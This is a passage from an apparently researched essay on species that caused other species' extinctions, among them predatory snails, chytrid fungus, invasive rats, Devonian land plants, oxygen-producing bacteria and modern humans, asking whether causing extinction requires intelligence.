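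The wolfsnail hunts by following the slime trails of other snails, along the ground and several metres up trees. Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, calculates that one wolfsnail eats 45 to 52 *Partula*-sized snails a year. *Partula* are small tree snails, and nearly every species in French Polynesia lives on a single island. They bear 4 to 41 live young a year, depending on the species, and have no documented natural predators. They were therefore naive prey that bred too slowly to make up for heavy losses.

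Clarke, Murray and Johnson reported in *The Extinction of Endemic Species by a Program of Biological Control* (1984) that the wolfsnail advanced about 1.2 km a year on Moorea and eliminated *Partula* as it went. On Raiatea, Gerlach estimated that the wolfsnails on one hectare would eat at least 45,450 tree snails a year, while the hectare could have held at most 36,667 before they arrived. This comparison leaves out births, but surveys found that tree snails disappeared about as fast as it suggests, with most populations gone within two years of the wolfsnail's arrival.

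The cause is much clearer here than in Lake Victoria, because the wolfsnail reached different islands and valleys at different times. In 1991 Huahine had no wolfsnails, and its tree snails were still abundant. By 1994 the wolfsnail was there and the tree snails had almost disappeared. People had taken enormous numbers of *Partula* before the wolfsnail arrived. The biologist Henry Crampton collected about 400,000 tree snails in the early twentieth century, and islanders made necklaces of about 250 shells each. The snails mostly withstood this, perhaps because necklace makers took only adults and left the young to grow up, whereas the wolfsnail ate snails of every age.

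By Gerlach's count, the wolfsnail invasion eliminated at least 39 of the 51 *Partula* species in the Society Islands from the wild. Ten of these survive in captivity. Coote and Loève's *From 61 species to five* (2003) reported heavier losses, but biologists have since found more survivors and now recognise fewer species. Some of the survivors live on high peaks, or on a stretch of Tahiti's coast that few wolfsnails have reached. Others breed unusually fast or live high in the trees.

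Wolfsnails had other prey too, since they eat most kinds of snail. Their numbers fell once most of the tree snails were gone, but that was too late for most *Partula* species. The fall may have saved the rest, because the remaining wolfsnails seem too few to wipe out their scattered colonies.

Predator and prey were both land snails, and neither was probably much more intelligent than the other. The wolfsnail needed only a suitable sense organ and a simple rule to follow a slime trail. The tree snails could not avoid leaving one, which had not been dangerous before the wolfsnail arrived.

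### Bringing the tree snails back

Biologists noticed the losses early enough to collect some of the last snails. In 1991, for example, they took 246 from Huahine for breeding, shortly before the wolfsnail arrived there. One species, *Partula tohiveana*, descends from only four captive animals. Gerlach reports that in 2025, after about forty years, it became the first of the ten captive species to be re-established in the wild.

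Releases are continuing. *500 snails mailed to Tahiti to reclaim their natural habitat* (Bassi, September 2026) describes how the Detroit Zoo sent 500 adult *Partula* by overnight courier to the St. Louis Zoo, where keepers were putting them on a special diet before their journey to Tahiti. Each has an orange dot on its shell so that field workers can recognise it. The wolfsnail and a predatory flatworm from New Guinea are still on the islands. Gerlach therefore recommends setting up many separate colonies, so that snails from one can repopulate another after predators wipe it out.

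### What the introducers got wrong

The people who released these animals were far more intelligent than the animals and could read, consult experts and run trials. They still misjudged the results, though not all in the same way.

Both sides of the debate over the perch were partly right. The biologist Geoffrey Fryer argued in 1960 that most of the energy in food is lost at each step up a food chain, so a lake should yield a smaller catch of predators than of the fish they eat. He also called it "wishful thinking" to suppose that the perch would eat haplochromines and leave the valuable native tilapia alone. Anderson, in *Further Observations Concerning the Proposed Introduction of Nile Perch into Lake Victoria* (1961), replied for the fisheries department that the perch would certainly eat the haplochromines, which had little value. The perch did eat the haplochromines, as Anderson predicted.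 The native tilapia also declined, as Fryer feared, but the total catch rose about fivefold.

Neither of them centred the argument on the extinction of hundreds of species. In 1953 a fisheries adviser in London had written that exterminating stocks of fish was impossible "except in a few special cases." Biologists did not work out until the mid-1970s that the cichlids were an extraordinary group of species that had evolved rapidly from a common ancestor. The officials therefore underestimated the damage, but they intended part of it, because they wanted a fish that would eat the haplochromines.

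The scientists who urged caution also could not enforce it. Since 1950 it had been an offence to put a new species of fish into Lake Victoria, with exemptions for certain fisheries staff. If Pringle is right about the secret stocking, a handful of men from one department got around the law, the research programme and the objections of the region's experts by moving a few fish from one lake to another.

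The people who first released wolfsnails had a better excuse for not knowing the harm than those who released them later. Nobody monitored the snails on Tahiti or Moorea until 1980, three years after the second release. Clarke and colleagues published their warning in 1984. But people kept releasing wolfsnails on other Society Islands in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Moorean tree snail survival revisited*.

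## The chytrid fungus and the world's amphibians

People shipping frogs unknowingly carried the chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, or Bd, around the world, whereas officials knew they were releasing the perch and the snail. Biologists did not discover the fungus until 1998, and many of the species it harms had collapsed by then. Bd has no nervous system, so it is the clearest test so far of whether causing extinctions takes intelligence.

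### How the fungus spreads and kills

Bd spreads through tiny swimming cells called zoospores. A zoospore that reaches a frog settles in a skin cell and within a few days grows into a capsule full of new zoospores. The capsule releases them onto the skin and into the water, where they can infect other frogs or the same frog again. Frogs can also catch the fungus by touching each other.

Fungal skin infections rarely kill vertebrates other than amphibians. Amphibians are more vulnerable because their skin controls the exchange of water, salts and gases with their surroundings, as *The Deadly Chytrid Fungus* explains. In severe cases of chytridiomycosis, the disease the chytrid fungus causes, the outer skin thickens and absorbs salts poorly. According to *Investigating the potential neurotoxic effects of cell-free factors by Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, the shortage of salts eventually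 stops the heart.

*Early-diverging fungal phyla* reports that genetic evidence favours the explanation that the outbreaks on several continents began when new strains of the fungus reached amphibians that had not evolved with them. The alternative is that a changing environment made an already widespread fungus more dangerous. The fungus is most diverse on the Korean peninsula, where it has presumably lived for a long time, and biologists have reported no declines from it anywhere in Asia. *Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean Giant Frog (Calyptocephalella gayi) Captive Breeding Program* attributes the fungus's spread mainly to the amphibian trade, and particularly to the North American bullfrog, the world's most intensively farmed frog. Bullfrogs can carry light infections without symptoms, so traders had little reason to suspect they were infected.

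The timing of Bd's spread is less certain. *Ecophysiological Suitability of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Mexico* cites evidence of Bd in the United States in 1888 and in Mexico in 1894, long before the well-known die-offs. The amphibians infected then may have had time to adapt or carried a milder strain.

As on Guam, biologists took years to find the cause. In *Witnessing extinction in real time*, the biologist Karen Lips recalls returning to a protected site in Central America in December 1996. The weather was perfect for frogs and the habitat was intact, but many of the frogs her team caught died in their hands, which finally gave researchers bodies to examine.

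Museum specimens can sometimes help explain a die-off when nobody collected bodies at the time. Penn State's *Ecological cold case* (2026) describes a study of more than 370 frogs of 17 species from Boracéia, a research station in Brazil's Atlantic Forest where frogs died off between 1979 and 1982. None of the specimens from before 1979 had the fungus, but more than half of those from the 1980s did. However, the infected specimens came from species that had not declined, and the species that had declined most showed no infection. The researchers suspect that the infected species tolerated the fungus, and that frogs of the species that declined most died before anyone could collect them. That is plausible, but it leaves the timing of the fungus's arrival as the main evidence that it caused the die-off.

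### The disputed count of lost species

In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019), Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues tried to count the losses worldwide. They combined published research with the opinions of amphibian experts and the Red List, the main international register of threatened species. They attributed a decline to the disease if someone had diagnosed it in animals dying in the wild. Otherwise, they looked for a pattern of decline that fitted the disease. Most of the evidence was retrospective, because declines peaked in the 1980s.

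They concluded that chytridiomycosis had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5 percent of all known amphibians. Of these, 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 percent of their numbers. Bd accounted for 500 of the 501 declines, and a second, related fungus for the other. About three-quarters of the species lived in Mexico, Central America, the Caribbean or South America outside Brazil. Other notorious wildlife diseases have caused declines in far fewer species. White-nose syndrome, also a fungal disease, has reduced six species of bat, and West Nile virus has reduced 23 species of bird.

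The total was more than twice as large as earlier estimates (The New York Times, 2019). Lambert, Womack and twelve other biologists (2020) could not reproduce that total from the published data. By Scheele and colleagues' own grading of the evidence for each species, 11.6 percent of the cases relied on expert opinion alone, and 4.6 percent, or 23 species, had robust sampling from before and after the decline. The rest had some evidence of correlation, such as declines in other species at the same place.

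When the critics applied the same grading system to the same data, more than half of the species changed grade, and many dropped to expert opinion alone. About 22 percent of the entries they needed were blank or unclear. For 21 species, the only reference was a survey of expert opinion, although the grade implied stronger evidence. Even among the 23 species with supposedly the best evidence, the critics could not confirm the grade for more than three-quarters. They did not dispute that the disease had "irrefutably harmed amphibians," but they considered which species it had affected, and how many, an open question.

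Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020), in *Response to Comment*, called this reassessment narrow and incomplete, and stood by the figure of at least 501 species. They have a point, because many species disappeared before anyone could have tested them for Bd, and a missing test result does not show that the disease was absent. But the critics are right that readers should be able to see how much of a total comes from measurement rather than judgement. The figure of 501 is best read as an informed estimate by experts on these animals.

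Specialists have not all adopted the new numbers. In October 2026, the Panama Amphibian Rescue and Conservation Project's *Prior exposure to chytrid fungus does not protect harlequin toads* still linked the fungus to the decline or disappearance of roughly 200 species. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) put the extinctions at more than 70. A species that is extinct in the wild may also survive in captivity, and one that biologists presume extinct can turn up again. These doubts hardly affect the claim that a fungus can help wipe out a frog species. They matter more for estimating how often this happens, although even the lower totals are large.

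### Why an epidemic usually leaves survivors

Infectious disease is rarely recorded as a cause of extinction. McCallum and colleagues cite a review that attributed only 31 of 833 plant and animal extinctions to it, or about 4 percent. They think this is an undercount, since a pathogen is easy to overlook and hard to identify once its host is gone. But we should expect some of this rarity, because outbreaks tend to fade as hosts become scarce, which can save the hosts that remain.

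Suppose the first sick frog in a population of 10,000 infects three others, and every infection kills. Suppose too that transmission depends on density, so that a sick frog infects half as many others when half as many healthy frogs are left. The outbreak starts to shrink once the healthy frogs fall below a third of the original number, or about 3,333. It does not stop at once, because many frogs are still sick and keep infecting others.

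A short equation gives the final number of survivors. Let R be the number of others that the first case infects, and s the share of the population that escapes infection altogether. By the end, a share 1 − s has caught the disease, so each frog has faced an average of R × (1 − s) exposures that would have infected it. If exposures fall at random, the chance of having had none is

s = exp(−R × (1 − s))

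With R = 3, the solution is about 0.0595, so about 595 of the 10,000 frogs survive even though every infected frog dies. The survivors can then breed, and the disease can't cause another large outbreak until the population is back above 3,333.

| Others infected by the first case | Expected survivors out of 10,000 | Expected survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,032 | 20 |
| 3 | 595 | 6 |
| 5 | 70 | Fewer than 1 |
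| 10 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

The protection is weaker than it sounds when the theory is stated in the usual way, that a parasite dies out before its host. It depends on how many hosts there are at the start and how easily the disease spreads. The equation also leaves out births, differences between individuals and changes in behaviour, so it isn't enough to show whether a pandemic could kill every human.

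### Why the threshold did not protect the frogs

De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction*, reviewed the ways a disease can cause extinction despite this threshold. Of these, field studies most often cite small starting populations and reservoirs. A reservoir is a host or environment in which a pathogen persists while a more vulnerable host dies out. The lizards on Guam similarly sustained the snake while its more vulnerable prey died out.

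Water can be one such reservoir. Louca, Lampo and Doebeli (2014), in *Assessing host extinction risk following exposure to Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, built a model of a frog population that catches Bd from zoospores in the water. If Z is the number of zoospores in the water, their equation for it amounts to

dZ/dt = (zoospores released by infected frogs) − μ × (Z − Z₀)

where μ is the rate at which free zoospores are lost and Z₀ is the number that other sources would maintain if there were no infected frogs. With Z₀ at zero, the water gradually clears as the frogs disappear. With Z₀ above zero, the last frog still faces infection every time it enters the water.

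Louca and colleagues ran the model thousands of times with different values for survival, breeding and infection. In some runs the frogs died out, in others they lost the fungus, and in others the two persisted together, usually with far fewer frogs than before. Extinction became almost certain once Z₀ was large enough. The frogs could also die out without an outside source if zoospores survived for a long time in the water or mud, because the infection then eased too late to save them.

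It is harder to say how large Z₀ is in real ponds. Researchers have reported Bd on water birds and crayfish, but *Dynamics of Chytridiomycosis during the Breeding Season in an Australian Alpine Amphibian* found none on the crayfish it tested. The same study identified the common froglet as a much more likely source, since every froglet tested had the fungus, and at higher levels than the alpine tree frogs that share its ponds. Infected tree frogs die after the breeding season, so almost all the adults are new each year, and most of them arrive uninfected. Without another host, the fungus would have trouble lasting from one year to the next.

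Tadpoles can also help the fungus persist. In some species they carry Bd without becoming ill, because they have much less of the kind of skin it infects, and they can pass it to adults. But tolerant tadpoles also grow up to replace the adults that die, so in the model they sometimes made extinction more likely and sometimes less likely.

A reservoir species need not be especially resistant. In Australia, *Litoria lesueurii* catches Bd more often than the critically endangered *Litoria spenceri* and is more likely to die of it, according to *Differential recruitment drives pathogen‐mediated competition between species in an amphibian chytridiomycosis system*. *L. lesueurii* still does well because it produces far more young, and its large numbers add to the infection around *L. spenceri*. Ringwaldt, Troy and colleagues (2026) studied four frog species in Tasmania and also doubt that differences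 in susceptibility explain which species decline (*Differential Susceptibility May Not Drive Chytridiomycosis Related Declines in Multi‐Host Amphibian Communities*).

Transmission also may not slow as the population thins. Frogs that gather at a pond to breed, for instance, might each meet about as many others when the population is small as when it is large. Suppose that, in the example above, each sick frog keeps meeting the same number of frogs however few are left alive. With R still at 3 and every infection fatal, all the frogs die. When only one healthy frog remains, about 460 sick ones are still alive to infect it.

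Bd probably lies between these two extremes. Infection through water makes transmission less dependent on frog density, but fewer frogs still release fewer zoospores. Valenzuela Sanchez (2017) lists density-dependent transmission among the possible reasons some infected populations persist, along with milder infections and enough young frogs to make up for the deaths.

There is straightforward evidence that small populations are at greater risk. Bolker's course notes, *host population dynamics*, give the golden toad of Costa Rica as an example of a small population lost to Bd. Scheele and colleagues found that species with large ranges declined less severely, perhaps because some of their habitat was too dry or otherwise unsuitable for the fungus. Some of this pattern may come from the records, since biologists can more easily confirm the extinction of a species that lived in only one place.

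The last known members of the tree snail species *Partula turgida* lived in a colony at London Zoo, where a microscopic parasite killed them. McCallum and colleagues consider this one of the very few extinctions whose final cause is certainly an infectious disease. But the species had already disappeared from the wild for other reasons.

All three exceptions therefore apply to Bd to some degree, with the best evidence for reservoirs. They also help explain how one fungus could affect so many species. A disease that infects only one kind of frog has trouble spreading once that frog becomes rare, but Bd infects hundreds of kinds and can persist as long as some of them survive.

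### Recoveries and failed returns

Recovery has been slow and patchy. Scheele and colleagues found early signs of recovery in 60 of the 292 surviving species whose population trends were known. That is about 20 percent of that group and 12 percent of all the species that had declined. Most of these signs were small increases in particular populations. A species that had lost more than 90 percent of its numbers, but was average in other respects, had less than a one in ten chance of showing any recovery. At the time of the study, 197 species were still declining.

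At Boracéia, one of the more encouraging sites, researchers who returned between 2022 and 2024 found 12 of the 17 species in the museum collection. The other five may be locally extinct. Most amphibians there seem to have recovered, although the fungus is still present, and the pattern of infections suggests that the species that once declined have evolved some tolerance to it.

Conservationists have tried to use this kind of evolution. *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery* (Knapp, Wilber and colleagues, 2024) reports that returning resistant frogs to places where the fungus persists helped a population recover over a wide area. Some midwife toads also survive outbreaks that kill others, possibly because they develop a varied set of protective skin chemicals earlier in life, according to SciTechDaily's *These Toads Are Surviving a Deadly Fungus* (2026).

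Other species have shown little sign of adapting. Researchers in the Panama project tested whether an earlier infection could work like a vaccine for the Pirre harlequin toad. They infected captive-bred toads, cured them with an antifungal drug, waited 90 days and exposed them again, along with toads that had no previous exposure. All the exposed toads died, and the previously infected ones died faster. Their immune systems had not recovered from the first infection, even though the researchers could no longer detect any fungus. About 93 percent of harlequin toad species are now threatened with extinction.

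Captive breeding can save a species even when it has no safe habitat to return to. The Kihansi spray toad, from a single gorge in Tanzania, is thriving in captivity, but *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus* warns that contaminated habitat can wipe out one released population after another. The researchers found Bd still present in the gorge two decades after it was discovered there, and identified a new species that carries it. People have no proven way to clear the fungus from the wild, so some are looking for places where it does less harm. The Panama Amphibian Rescue and Conservation Project's *Climate Refuges May Be Key To Restoring Imperiled Amphibians* (2026) describes possible sites in Panama where frogs might live alongside the fungus.

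### The Christmas Island rats

Among mammals, the best candidates for extinction by disease are two species of rat from Christmas Island, which covers 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. Collectors described both species as abundant in 1887. Black rats probably arrived on the ship *Hindustan* in 1899. Nobody saw either native species after 1905, and both were thought extinct by 1908.

Shortly before the native rats died out, people saw sick ones crawling along footpaths. The parasitologist H. E. Durham suspected a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite that fleas might have carried from the black rats. Most black rats survive the infection, so they could have acted as a reservoir, while the native rats had not been exposed to it before.

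A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean)*, looked for the parasite's DNA in 21 museum specimens. They found trypanosome DNA in six rats, all collected after the black rats arrived, and none in three native rats collected earlier. They also checked whether the native rats had disappeared by interbreeding with the black rats, but the supposed hybrids were ordinary black rats.

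The samples are very small, and no one has specimens of the same species from both before and after 1899, which weakens the comparison. The three earlier specimens were all *Rattus nativitatis*, and the later native specimens were all *Rattus macleari*, the other native species. Only two of the six *R. macleari* specimens tested positive, and only one of those results held up in both laboratories. No one can now test whether the infection was deadly to either species.

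Black rats might instead have eaten the native rats or competed with them for food. Wyatt and colleagues think this less likely because black rats share eight of the Marshall Islands with another rat species, in some cases probably for centuries. The native Christmas Island shrew, which the parasite would probably not infect, also survived until at least 1985. Neither argument is conclusive, but together with the sick rats on the footpaths they make disease the most plausible explanation. If disease was the cause, the black rats replaced two close relatives because they could survive a parasite that the native rats could not, and there is no evidence that they were more intelligent.

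## Plants and microbes that changed the air and the seas

A species can cause extinctions as a side effect, by changing the water or air that others depend on. Unlike a predator or parasite, it does not live on its victims, so their decline doesn't slow it. Two well-known candidates are the land plants that spread before the Late Devonian mass extinction, about 372 million years ago, and the bacteria that added oxygen to the air about 2.4 billion years ago.

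### How roots could suffocate the sea

Early in the Devonian period, plants had shallow roots and grew close to water, leaving continental interiors mostly bare. Over the next tens of millions of years, the first forests spread inland. They included *Archaeopteris*, a tree up to 30 metres tall and the first known plant whose roots were both deep and wide.

The geologist Thomas Algeo, the botanist Stephen Scheckler and others argued in the 1990s that these roots helped cause a mass extinction at sea. Plants need phosphorus, and their roots release acids that free it from rock. Rain washes some of it into rivers, which carry it to the ocean. There it fertilises algae. When the algae die, the microbes that decompose them use up the oxygen in the water, and animals that cannot leave the area suffocate.

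Two further effects could have prolonged the damage. Mud without oxygen releases phosphorus back into the water, which feeds more algae. When dead algae are buried in the seabed, their carbon stays out of the air, so carbon dioxide levels fall and the climate cools.

Plants would not have needed to cover much land to start this process. Smart, Filippelli and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced terrestrial nutrient release during the Devonian emergence and expansion of forests*, cite an estimate that moss can speed up the release of phosphorus from rock by as much as 60 times. If bare land releases one unit of phosphorus per unit of area and newly planted land releases 60, and plants cover a share f of the land, the total is

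1 + 59 × f

The total doubles when f reaches 1/59, or about 1.7 percent. If plants speed up the release only 30 times, they need to cover about 3.4 percent. The surge is temporary, because the supply of easily dissolved phosphorus runs down.

### What died

The main extinction came in two pulses. Smart and colleagues put the losses at about 40 percent of marine families and 60 percent of genera. These are groups of related species, and a group survives if even one of its species does, so the share of species lost is normally higher. *Recurring marine phosphorus spikes during major palaeozoic mass extinctions and climate change* (Dodd, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at about 80 percent of marine fauna, though some estimates are much lower.

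Warm, shallow tropical seas suffered the heaviest losses, and reef-building animals were among the main victims. Animals in deeper water and nearer the poles did better. The victims also included free-swimming animals, some with brains, which is why Richards and colleagues cite this as a case of less intelligent species exterminating more intelligent ones. That description fits if plants caused the extinctions, but a whole group of plants would be responsible, not one species.

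### The evidence for plants

Smart and colleagues looked for the phosphorus in ancient lake and river deposits at five sites in Greenland, mainland Scotland and Orkney, which together span about 15 million years. They compared it with metals such as titanium, which also wash out of eroding rock, to distinguish a surge of nutrients from an ordinary increase in mud.

Four sites had surges, and those whose length Smart and colleagues could estimate lasted from about 34,000 to 600,000 years. The fifth site, Hoxa Head in Orkney, had no clear surge in 2.1 million years. Its rocks formed in a quiet period between two extinction events, when the hypothesis predicts no surge.

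The phosphorus surges match the extinctions less closely than they first appear to. Two of the four records with surges end before the nearest extinction event begins, and only one, from Heintzbjerg in Greenland, covers the main Late Devonian extinction. But at Heintzbjerg, where phosphorus normally built up at 100 to 200 micromoles per square centimetre every thousand years, the rate peaked at 4,000 to 8,000 during the second pulse of extinction. Many of the surges at the five sites came in wet periods, when more rain would have washed more phosphorus off the land even without new plants. Smart and colleagues think runoff can't explain all of them, because some came when rock was weathering more slowly.

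All five sites were in one region, and deposits on land show only what rivers could have carried to the sea. Dodd and colleagues measured phosphate in carbonate rocks, which take it up from seawater as they form. Their three Late Devonian sites are in Western Australia, South China and Nevada. At all three, phosphorus peaked around the start of the second extinction pulse and then fell. Uranium in the rocks suggests that oxygen-poor water spread as phosphorus rose.

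Phosphorus peaked again after the extinction, and oxygen-poor water seems to have spread again, but no further wave of extinctions followed, perhaps because the most vulnerable species had already died out. Dodd and colleagues suggest that this second peak delayed the recovery. A surge of phosphorus therefore did not always cause a mass extinction. The measurements also don't show where the phosphorus came from, and volcanic activity could have increased the supply too.

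### Volcanoes, cooling and fire

Several volcanic regions were active around the time of the extinction, including a very large one in Siberia. In *Massive wildfires followed oceanic anoxic events*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found mercury and coronene in shale from Tennessee, both possible traces of eruptions. Volcanoes emit mercury, and coronene forms when plant matter burns at very high temperatures, for example under lava. Neither is conclusive. Mercury can also come from eroding soil, and it collects in mud that lacks oxygen.

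Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, argue that volcanoes don't fit the evidence for the Late Devonian extinction. Large eruptions add carbon dioxide to the air and warm the planet over the long term, but the Late Devonian climate cooled and unusually large amounts of carbon were buried in the seabed. Algeo and Shen also reject a meteorite impact, because the two craters that researchers had linked to the extinction are at least five million years too old.

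Algeo helped to develop the plant hypothesis, so this is not a neutral verdict. But he and Shen admit that nobody has found clear evidence of an important new group of plants appearing just before the extinction. *Archaeopteris* had already existed for roughly 15 million years by then. They answer that the plant fossil record is patchy, and that a group may have evolved in a poorly studied region and spread later. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because one could attribute almost any mismatch in timing to gaps in the record.

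Tropical seas cooled by more than 5 °C, which could have killed many tropical species by itself. The cooling may still have been part of the same chain of events, if buried algae took enough carbon out of the air. In Dodd and colleagues' computer model, extra phosphorus cooled the planet, but by about 5 °C only in runs where the carbon record changed far more than it does in real rocks. Either something else contributed to the cooling, or the model's climate responds too weakly to carbon dioxide.

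Some researchers had also suggested that the sea began to lose oxygen because wildfires washed nutrients into it. Lu and colleagues sampled the Tennessee shale centimetre by centimetre and found that traces of fire increased only after the loss of oxygen had peaked. They think carbon burial caused the fires, because it leaves more oxygen in the air, which helps things burn. The air would then have gained oxygen while parts of the sea lost it.

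Plants probably contributed to the extinction, but researchers haven't settled how much. The explanations can be combined. Smart and colleagues suggest that volcanic carbon dioxide helped the forests spread by making the climate warmer and wetter.

Algeo and Shen think that earlier, moss-like plants also triggered the Late Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago. Dodd and colleagues found little phosphorus in the sea during the first pulse of that extinction, which suggests that falling temperatures and sea levels started it. If Algeo and Shen are right about both extinctions, plants triggered only two of the five largest extinctions of the past 500 million years. Such events are rare, though each wiped out far more species than the snake, the perch or the frog fungus did.

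### Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation

Cyanobacteria are microbes that live by photosynthesis, using sunlight to split water and releasing oxygen as waste. Before life began, oxygen made up about one part in a trillion of the air near the ground, according to *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*. It stayed below one part in a million even after this kind of photosynthesis evolved, and there may have been 100 to 10,000 times as much methane.

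*Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* cites chemical evidence that photosynthesis may have been producing oxygen up to about 600 million years before the gas built up in the air. Oxygen reacts with dissolved iron, volcanic gases and other substances, so it could accumulate only once microbes produced it faster than these reactions removed it. This shift became permanent between about 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation.

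The rise in oxygen itself is well established. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* lists several independent signs in the rocks. River sandstones from before the rise contain grains of uraninite, a uranium mineral that breaks down in oxygen, while later ones do not. Sediments coloured red by iron oxide, the main ingredient of rust, began to appear on land, and a pattern in sulfur that forms only in air with almost no oxygen disappeared.

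The evidence that this killed large numbers of species is much weaker. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* describes an extinction of microbes adapted to life without oxygen and calls it "one of the most disastrous biological events" the planet has known. Its claim that oxygen rose to about today's level is also doubtful. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* supports a figure of about a tenth of that for the long period that followed.

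Algeo and Shen consider mass mortality a reasonable inference but say there is still little evidence of a mass extinction. Oxygen damages cells that have no defence against it, so it must have made many places uninhabitable for some microbes. But microbes leave few fossils that can be identified by species. The oldest fossils that researchers interpret as cyanobacteria are only about 1.9 billion years old, hundreds of millions of years younger than the change that cyanobacteria caused. A record with such gaps would probably also miss most of the species that the oxygen wiped out.

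Some indirect evidence comes from living microbes. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* compares microbes from a sulfur-rich, oxygen-free habitat with those in nearby water exposed to oxygen. The oxygen-free habitat had far more kinds of microbes, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the rise of oxygen cut back ancient lineages. The comparison shows that oxygen can limit which microbes live in a place today, but not how many species died out 2.4 billion years ago. The microbes in the oxygen-free habitat also belong to lineages that survived.

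Many other microbes still live without oxygen, in mud, deep water and the guts of animals. The Great Oxidation may therefore have caused many local extinctions while leaving refuges for many of the microbes it displaced. Even if it exterminated many species, we could learn little from it about intelligence, because cyanobacteria and the species they killed off were all microbes.

### Hundreds of thousands of years instead of decades

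Guam lost most of its forest birds within about 40 years of the snake's arrival, and Lake Victoria's cichlids collapsed about 30 years after people released the perch. By contrast, Lu and colleagues estimate that the second pulse of the Late Devonian extinction lasted about 405,000 years and the whole crisis perhaps 900,000. The Great Oxidation may have taken as long as 200 million years. Organisms without minds can make a place unliveable for others, but neither the Devonian extinction nor the Great Oxidation is evidence that they can do so to a whole planet within a human lifetime.

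These figures describe how long each crisis lasted, not how quickly any one species died out. In the Tennessee shale, the crisis occupies about 40 centimetres of rock. If those layers formed over 405,000 years, each centimetre represents about 10,000 years on average, so a die-off that took a century would be almost impossible to distinguish from one that took several thousand years.

The size of the ocean is one reason for the slow pace. Smart and colleagues cite estimates that phosphorus stays in the modern ocean for 15,000 to 50,000 years on average before the seabed takes it up. If P is the amount in the ocean and τ is this average time, then

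dP/dt = (phosphorus from rivers) − P/τ

Suppose that τ is 20,000 years and that rivers suddenly start to carry twice as much phosphorus. After t years, the amount in the ocean has risen by a share of

1 − exp(−t/τ)

That is only 0.5 percent after a century, about 5 percent after a thousand years and 63 percent after 20,000 years. The equation treats the ocean as one well-mixed body of water, but shallow, enclosed seas, like many in the Devonian, could change sooner. In Lake Victoria, which is smaller still, nutrient pollution removed the oxygen from the deeper water within decades.

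How fast the air or sea changes also depends on the strength of the source. If rivers carried a hundred times as much phosphorus as before, the amount in the ocean would double in about 200 years. Such changes can therefore be fast, and the fastest current example comes from an intelligent species. People have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half in roughly two centuries, mostly by burning fossil fuels. Algeo and Shen put human-caused warming in the same category as the spread of land plants, as a change that living things set off, but burning those fuels took technology that no plant or microbe has.

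## Neanderthals and modern humans

A species can also displace another by using the same food and land slightly better. The best-studied possible example is the replacement of the Neanderthals (*Homo neanderthalensis*) by modern humans (*Homo sapiens*). Of the well-known extinctions, this one involved the most evenly matched species.

Neanderthals lived across Eurasia, from Portugal to the Altai mountains of Siberia, for more than 300,000 years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe from Africa. Researchers still disagree about whether modern humans had any advantage over them and, if so, whether that advantage had anything to do with intelligence.

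### Thousands of years of overlap

Revised radiocarbon dates show that Neanderthals disappeared at different times in different regions (Currie and Meneganzin, *Not by demography alone*, 2022). The paper puts their overlap with modern humans at 6,000 years or more in Europe, and at up to 20,000 including the Levant. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018) cites a lower estimate of 2,600 to 5,400 years.

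The last Neanderthals may have lived in southern Iberia, which modern humans reached late. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* dates their disappearance there to perhaps 36,000 years ago. Late dates from Iberia are open to doubt because contamination with modern carbon makes a sample look younger than it is.

Modern humans did not win every encounter. Some reached the Levant 90,000 years ago or earlier, and may then have died out or merged with the local Neanderthals. People who lived at Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria between 46,000 and 43,000 years ago seem to have left no descendants among later Europeans. If modern humans were always the stronger competitor, they took a long time to benefit from it.

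### Tools, ornaments and brains

Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, compared the archaeological records of Neanderthals and modern humans and rejected many archaeologists' assumption that modern humans were superior in weapons, hunting and much else. Neanderthals controlled fire, made at least simple clothes and treated severe injuries. In the Levant, before modern humans replaced Neanderthals, the two groups' material culture was indistinguishable.

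There is also growing evidence that Neanderthals behaved symbolically. Currie and Meneganzin point to personal ornaments at Neanderthal sites that predate the arrival of modern humans in Europe, so Neanderthals can't have copied the idea from modern humans there. Brain size doesn't distinguish the two populations either, according to Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016).

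There is some evidence on the other side. Neanderthals left fewer ornaments than the modern humans who followed them. Around the time of the replacement and over the next 10,000 years, art became much more common in Europe and tools became more varied and complex. Population density rose two- to tenfold in many places. But Kolodny and Feldman (2017) suggest in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* that these cultural changes may have resulted from the meeting of the two populations and the move into new territory. In Siberia, East Asia and the ancient landmass of Australia and New Guinea, the full set of changes appeared only 10,000 to 20,000 years later.

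Artifacts are also an indirect measure of intelligence. A larger population can support a more elaborate culture even if its members are no cleverer, so population size could explain the difference in tools. Archaeologists still dispute whether there was a cognitive gap, and the evidence doesn't rule one out.

### Interbreeding and the word extinction

Most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA, usually 1 to 4 percent of their genome. Different people carry different fragments, and together these cover about a fifth of the Neanderthal genome. Researchers have sequenced the genomes of six early modern humans who lived in Eurasia while Neanderthals were still alive, and four of the six had recent Neanderthal ancestors.

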